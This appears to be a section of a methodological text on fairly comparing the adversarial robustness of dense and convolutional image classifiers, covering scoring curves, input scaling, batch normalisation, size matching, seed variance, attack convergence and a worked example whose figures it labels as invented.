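The score is defined with areas under robustness curves, but mean distances give the same result because the area under a complete curve is the mean distance. Suppose network A has distances of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 on three images, and network B has 0.05 on each. The larger distances for each image are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.07. A scores 0.06 ÷ 0.07 = 86% and B scores 0.05 ÷ 0.07 = 71%, although at ε = 0.03 B classifies all three images correctly and A only two.

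The denominator is the same for every network, so the index ranks networks by mean distance. Adding a network to the pool can change all the scores but not the order of the networks already in it. Unlike Kunhardt and colleagues' score R, the index doesn't divide by clean accuracy, so an image the network misclassifies before any attack counts as zero.

Ranking networks by the index instead of by accuracy at a single ε can change which one comes first. On CIFAR-10 under the per-pixel limit, the network with the highest index (87.7%) has 66.7% accuracy at ε = 8/255, behind two others with 67.9% and 67.8%. These accuracy gaps are small for a sample of 1,000 images, but the same network is about four points ahead on the index.

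A single area under the curve can't show whether a network is strong against small changes or large ones, and Scionis and colleagues advise choosing between networks by the part of the curve that matters for the intended use. All their attacks rely on gradients, so a network with masked gradients would score too high. For two or three small networks, the full curves fit in one graph, and an index adds little.

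The curves should cover a range of ε that suits the dataset. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Risse and colleagues found two from different classes that differ by at most 0.27 in any pixel value. An image halfway between them is within 0.135 of both, so no classifier can be robust on both when ε is 0.135 or more. On MNIST the closest such pair differs by 0.88, so the limit is 0.44.

### Pixel scale

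If two networks rescale their inputs differently, the same ε can produce attacks of different strengths. CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, so adding 0.03 to standardised inputs (mean 0, standard deviation 1) changes the original image by only about 0.0075. A dense network attacked this way would look misleadingly robust compared with a CNN that takes pixels from 0 to 1.

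*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) reports an input-scaling error in an earlier study of networks that estimate motion between video frames. Two of the networks had received inputs scaled from −1 to 1, although they had been trained with a different scaling. With the right scaling, their errors fell markedly both with and without an attack. One of them was still vulnerable, so the earlier study's main conclusion held, but its error rates were too high for both networks.

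In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) avoid the problem the same way Inkawhich's code does. They attack the original pixels and rescale the result for each network.

### Normalisation inside the network

Batch normalisation can affect robustness more than many changes of architecture do. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained VGG networks (plain stacks of convolutional layers) on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with 20-step PGD.

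| Layers | Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 89.3% | 55.6% |
| 8 | Yes | 90.5% | 40.6% |
| 11 | No | 90.4% | 53.7% |
| 11 | Yes | 91.2% | 43.8% |
| 13 | No | 91.7% | 40.3% |
| 13 | Yes | 93.0% | 28.5% |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by about one point and lowered accuracy under PGD by 10 to 15. Between networks with the same normalisation, going from 8 to 11 layers changed accuracy under PGD by 3 points at most. Comparing the 8-layer network with batch normalisation to the 11-layer one without it would show a gap of 13 points, which could be wrongly credited to the extra layers.

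The networks with batch normalisation also had a higher initial learning rate, 0.1 instead of 0.01. In a shorter experiment with equal learning rates, the 8-layer networks differed by 17 points under PGD, so the learning rate doesn't explain the effect.

These accuracies are far too high for an attack with an ε of 0.03 on the original pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues' wide network, trained only on clean images, kept 3.5% accuracy at almost the same ε. Galloway and colleagues standardised their images, so their ε of 0.03 probably applies to the standardised values, which would make it about 2/255 on the original scale. Comparisons within the table are still valid in this respect, because the same attack was used on all the networks.

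*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that batch normalisation gave more robust networks than group or instance normalisation, with three runs of each. It didn't test a network without normalisation, so the result doesn't show whether batch normalisation is better than none. To compare dense and convolutional networks, the experimenter can leave normalisation out of both, or train both with and without it.

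### Parameters or computation

A larger network may be more robust because of its size alone, so an experimenter has to decide which measure of size to match, such as parameter count or computation. A dense network and a convolutional network with the same number of parameters require very different amounts of computation, because a convolutional filter uses each weight at hundreds of positions, while a dense layer uses each weight once.

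The table gives the counts for the two MNIST networks from the first section and for two wider dense networks, each of which matches the CNN in one respect. Both wider networks keep the original three-to-one ratio between the hidden layers.

| Network | Parameters | Multiplications per image | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1,199,882 | 11,992,448 | 58,624 |
| Dense, 300 and 100 units | 266,610 | 266,200 | 400 |
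| Dense, 1,053 and 351 units | 1,200,079 | 1,198,665 | 1,404 |
| Dense, 4,932 and 1,644 units | 11,997,922 | 11,991,336 | 6,576 |

The CNN needs 45 times as many multiplications as the original dense network. If the dense network is enlarged to match the CNN's parameter count, the CNN still needs ten times as many multiplications. Enlarging the dense network further to match the CNN's computation gives it ten times as many parameters as the CNN. Neither enlarged network has the same number of hidden units as the CNN.

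An experimenter can train both wider networks instead of choosing one. If the CNN's curve is above both of theirs, neither parameters nor computation is likely to explain its lead. If the CNN beats only one of them, the result depends on whether size is measured in parameters or computation. Lee and Chandrakasan found that width can also mask gradients, so the largest dense network needs an especially careful attack.

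### Training recipe and clean accuracy

Identical training settings can favour the architecture they were originally chosen for. Khan and colleagues trained every network for 50 epochs so that none had a larger budget. On small photographs from ten ImageNet classes, networks with an extra penalty in their training loss learned more slowly and were less fully trained when training stopped. Their validation accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 74.7% for networks without the penalty.

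A fairer rule is to give each architecture the same number of trial runs for choosing its learning rate, weight decay and training length, and to choose these settings by the same criterion for both. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are equally legitimate criteria, but choosing by clean accuracy alone would favour batch normalisation in the table above, even though it greatly reduces robustness.

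Even well-tuned networks usually differ in clean accuracy. Stopping each network's training at a chosen accuracy removes that difference but may favor whichever architecture learns faster, as in the experiment by Fawzi and colleagues.

Göpfert defined a second curve that removes the effect of clean accuracy without changing the training. This margin curve shows the share of images whose predicted label can be changed by a perturbation within ε, whether or not the original prediction was right. At ε = 0, the curve is zero for every network. Its drawback is that it counts a wrong prediction as a success if no perturbation within ε changes it, so a network that gives all images the same label gets a perfect result, as it does on the score R.

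The simplest way to account for a difference in clean accuracy is to train both networks fully, report their clean accuracy, and plot accuracy under attack twice, once as measured and once divided by clean accuracy. If the networks rank in the same order in both plots, the difference in clean accuracy probably doesn't explain the ranking.

### Several seeds

The random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. Estimates of its effect vary enormously.

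| Networks | Runs | Measure | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 5 | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 8/255 | 50.48% | 0.20 points |
| Dense, MNIST (Kunhardt and colleagues) | 20 | Score R | 0.313 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-50, MNIST (Kunhardt and colleagues) | 20 | Score R | 0.572 | 0.040 |
| Four-layer ResNet, MNIST (Le and Cao) | 10 | Images proven robust, ε = 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |

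The last row comes from Le and Cao (2026), *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten networks that differed only in their seed, stopping each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of 100 images. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057 points, about 1/500 of the standard deviation of the share of images proven robust.

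This spread probably reflects how easily each network can be verified more than how robust it is. A change of 0.007 is small for MNIST, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a mean DeepFool distance of 0.10 on an ordinary CNN. All ten networks are probably robust at 0.007 on nearly all the images, but an image counts as proven only if the verifier finishes in time, which depends on the number of unstable units. Attacking the same images would show how much of the spread comes from differences in robustness.

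Measured attack distances seem steadier from seed to seed. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) repeated an MNIST experiment with five seeds and found that the distance for a given image varied less between seeds than distances varied between images. Variation between seeds also depends on the training method. Wong and colleagues report that their version of FGSM training gave very consistent robustness on MNIST across seeds, while robustness varied widely with the earlier random-step version by Tramèr and colleagues.

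ResNet-50 varied 40 times as much as the dense network in the table, so one architecture's spread can't be used to estimate another's. Three to five runs of each are enough to reveal a large spread, but not to measure it precisely. Failed runs also belong in the results. Galloway and colleagues found that one seed in ten failed to train for their 13-layer network without batch normalisation, and they reported the first three successful runs.

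Le and Cao argue that choosing the best seed, unlike averaging over seeds, amounts to tuning on the test images. Their MNIST networks ranked in nearly the same order on two halves of the test images, but on pictures of the surface of Mars the correlation between halves fell as low as 31%.

Repeating the training is more useful than repeating the attack with new seeds. *RobustBench* (2020) reports that accuracy barely changed across four AutoAttack seeds on each of four networks.

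### Separate images for calibrating and scoring

Choosing settings on the test images carries the risk noted for the experiment by Gerum and colleagues. The risk is small when choosing ε but larger when picking the best of many settings. An experimenter can avoid it by holding back part of the training set, say 5,000 images, making every choice on those, and using the test images only for the final scores.

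The experimenter can make an exception for attack settings and tune the number of steps, the step size and the loss on the test images, because every misclassified image the attack finds is a real failure.

### An attack that has converged on each network

An attack with the same settings can be more effective against one network than another. Forty PGD steps may be enough for a dense network but too few for a CNN, which would then look more robust than it is. The experimenter should double the number of steps separately for each network until accuracy stops falling, then use the larger number for both. Carlini and colleagues write that on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, attacks with a step size of 1/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they also cite a case that needed a million.

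Convergence shows only that more steps of the same attack won't help. A different loss, restarts or a gradient-free search may still find more errors, so the comparison should include these and the sanity tests described earlier.

When two attacks rank the networks differently, Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the attacks image by image, counting an image as broken if either attack breaks it. If FGSM and PGD each break 40 of 100 images on a network, and 30 of these are the same, together they break 50. The network's accuracy is then at most 50%, although each attack alone gives 60%. Each network gets one result, so the ranking doesn't depend on which attack is chosen.

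To save computation, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network if its curve under an attack that takes little computation is already below an established network's curve under one that takes a lot, because more effort could only lower the new network's curve. This rule is sound for saving time, but it doesn't prove which network is more robust, since a still stronger attack might lower the established network's curve more than the new one's. Proof requires a proven lower limit for one network that is above an upper limit for the other, as in the results of Mirman and colleagues.

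### A worked comparison

Suppose an experimenter has followed these steps and measured the following accuracies under PGD. The figures are invented.

| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 98% | 70% | 25% | – |
| Convolutional | 99% | 92% | 60% | 22% |

The targets are half of clean accuracy, 49% for the dense network and 49.5% for the CNN. Linear interpolation gives the half-accuracy strengths:

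- **Dense:** 0.05 + 0.05 × (70 − 49) ÷ (70 − 25) = 0.073
- **Convolutional:** 0.10 + 0.05 × (60 − 49.5) ÷ (60 − 22) = 0.114

Attacking each network at the strength that halves its accuracy would produce scores of 49% and 49.5%. These scores differ only because the clean accuracies differ, so the useful comparison is between the two attack strengths. The CNN withstands changes about 1.55 times as large before it loses half its accuracy.

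Accuracy at a shared ε gives a second comparison.

| Shared ε | Dense | Convolutional | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 92% | 22 points |
| 0.073 (dense network's strength) | 49% | 77% | 28 points |
| 0.10 | 25% | 60% | 35 points |
| 0.114 (CNN's strength) | at most 25% | 49.5% | at least 24.5 points |

The CNN is more accurate at every attack strength in this range. The size of its lead depends on ε, so anyone reporting only one row would have to justify the choice. The dense network wasn't measured above ε = 0.10, but any perturbation that fools it within 0.10 is also allowed at 0.114, so its accuracy at 0.114 is at most 25%.

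The gap between the two strengths, 0.040, also has to be large compared with the variation between training runs. The two runs of Inkawhich's CNN had half-accuracy strengths of 0.214 and 0.198, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.011. If both invented networks varied that much, the standard error of the gap would be 0.011 × √(2/k) for k runs of each. The gap would then be about two and a half standard errors with one run each and more than five with five runs each. A gap of 0.005 would be inconclusive in both cases.

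### Variants of one architecture

An experimenter testing a change to one architecture, such as a new penalty in the training loss, should use the same ε for every variant. That ε is the half-accuracy strength of the baseline, the network without the change.

With the dense network above as the baseline, ε is 0.073 and the baseline scores 49%. If one variant with a penalty scores 62% and another scores 41%, the first is more robust than the baseline at that attack strength and the second is less robust. Both scores have room to rise or fall. Recalibrating ε for each variant would return all of them to about half of their clean accuracy and hide these differences.

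A fixed ε works when comparing variants with a baseline because the baseline is a natural reference for choosing it. Two different architectures have no such reference, and an ε chosen from either one would favour a particular part of the curve. Even for variants, a few other values of ε are worth testing in case the curves cross. If a variant has much lower clean accuracy, the comparison also needs the second graph, which shows each model's accuracy divided by its clean accuracy.

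### Full curves in current practice

Khan and colleagues show how to report whole curves for small networks. They compared six classifiers on MNIST, combining three kinds of final layer with two ways of training the convolutional layers. One kind of final layer classifies an image by its nearest prototype, an example image for each class. One training method adds a penalty when random noise on an image changes the network's internal values too much.

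The researchers ran both FGSM and PGD at 41 strengths from 0 to 0.4 on MNIST and at 35 strengths from 0 to 0.067 on CIFAR-10. They trained each classifier five times, each time on a different four-fifths of the training images, tested it on the remaining fifth, and plotted the mean and standard deviation. They chose their settings before these runs.

On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty had 98.1% clean accuracy. At ε = 0.20, its accuracy was about 81% under FGSM and 53% under PGD, while the PGD accuracy of every classifier trained without the penalty was nearly zero. If accuracy keeps falling as steeply, its half-accuracy strength under PGD is just above 0.20. Under FGSM it is much higher, because accuracy was still about 43% at ε = 0.40.

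Some of the curves also cross. On CIFAR-10 under FGSM, two classifiers trained with the penalty led the ordinary prototype classifier at small ε but fell behind it as ε grew. A table with results at only one small ε would not have shown this change.

The attack is the weakest part of the experiment. Khan and colleagues used one random start for PGD and no gradient-free search. They attacked the prototype classifiers through a different loss from the others, so part of the difference between final layers could come from how well the attack works on each loss. They also report that an early version mistakenly included the training penalty in the loss that the attack tried to increase, which weakened the attack and made the networks look much more robust than they were.
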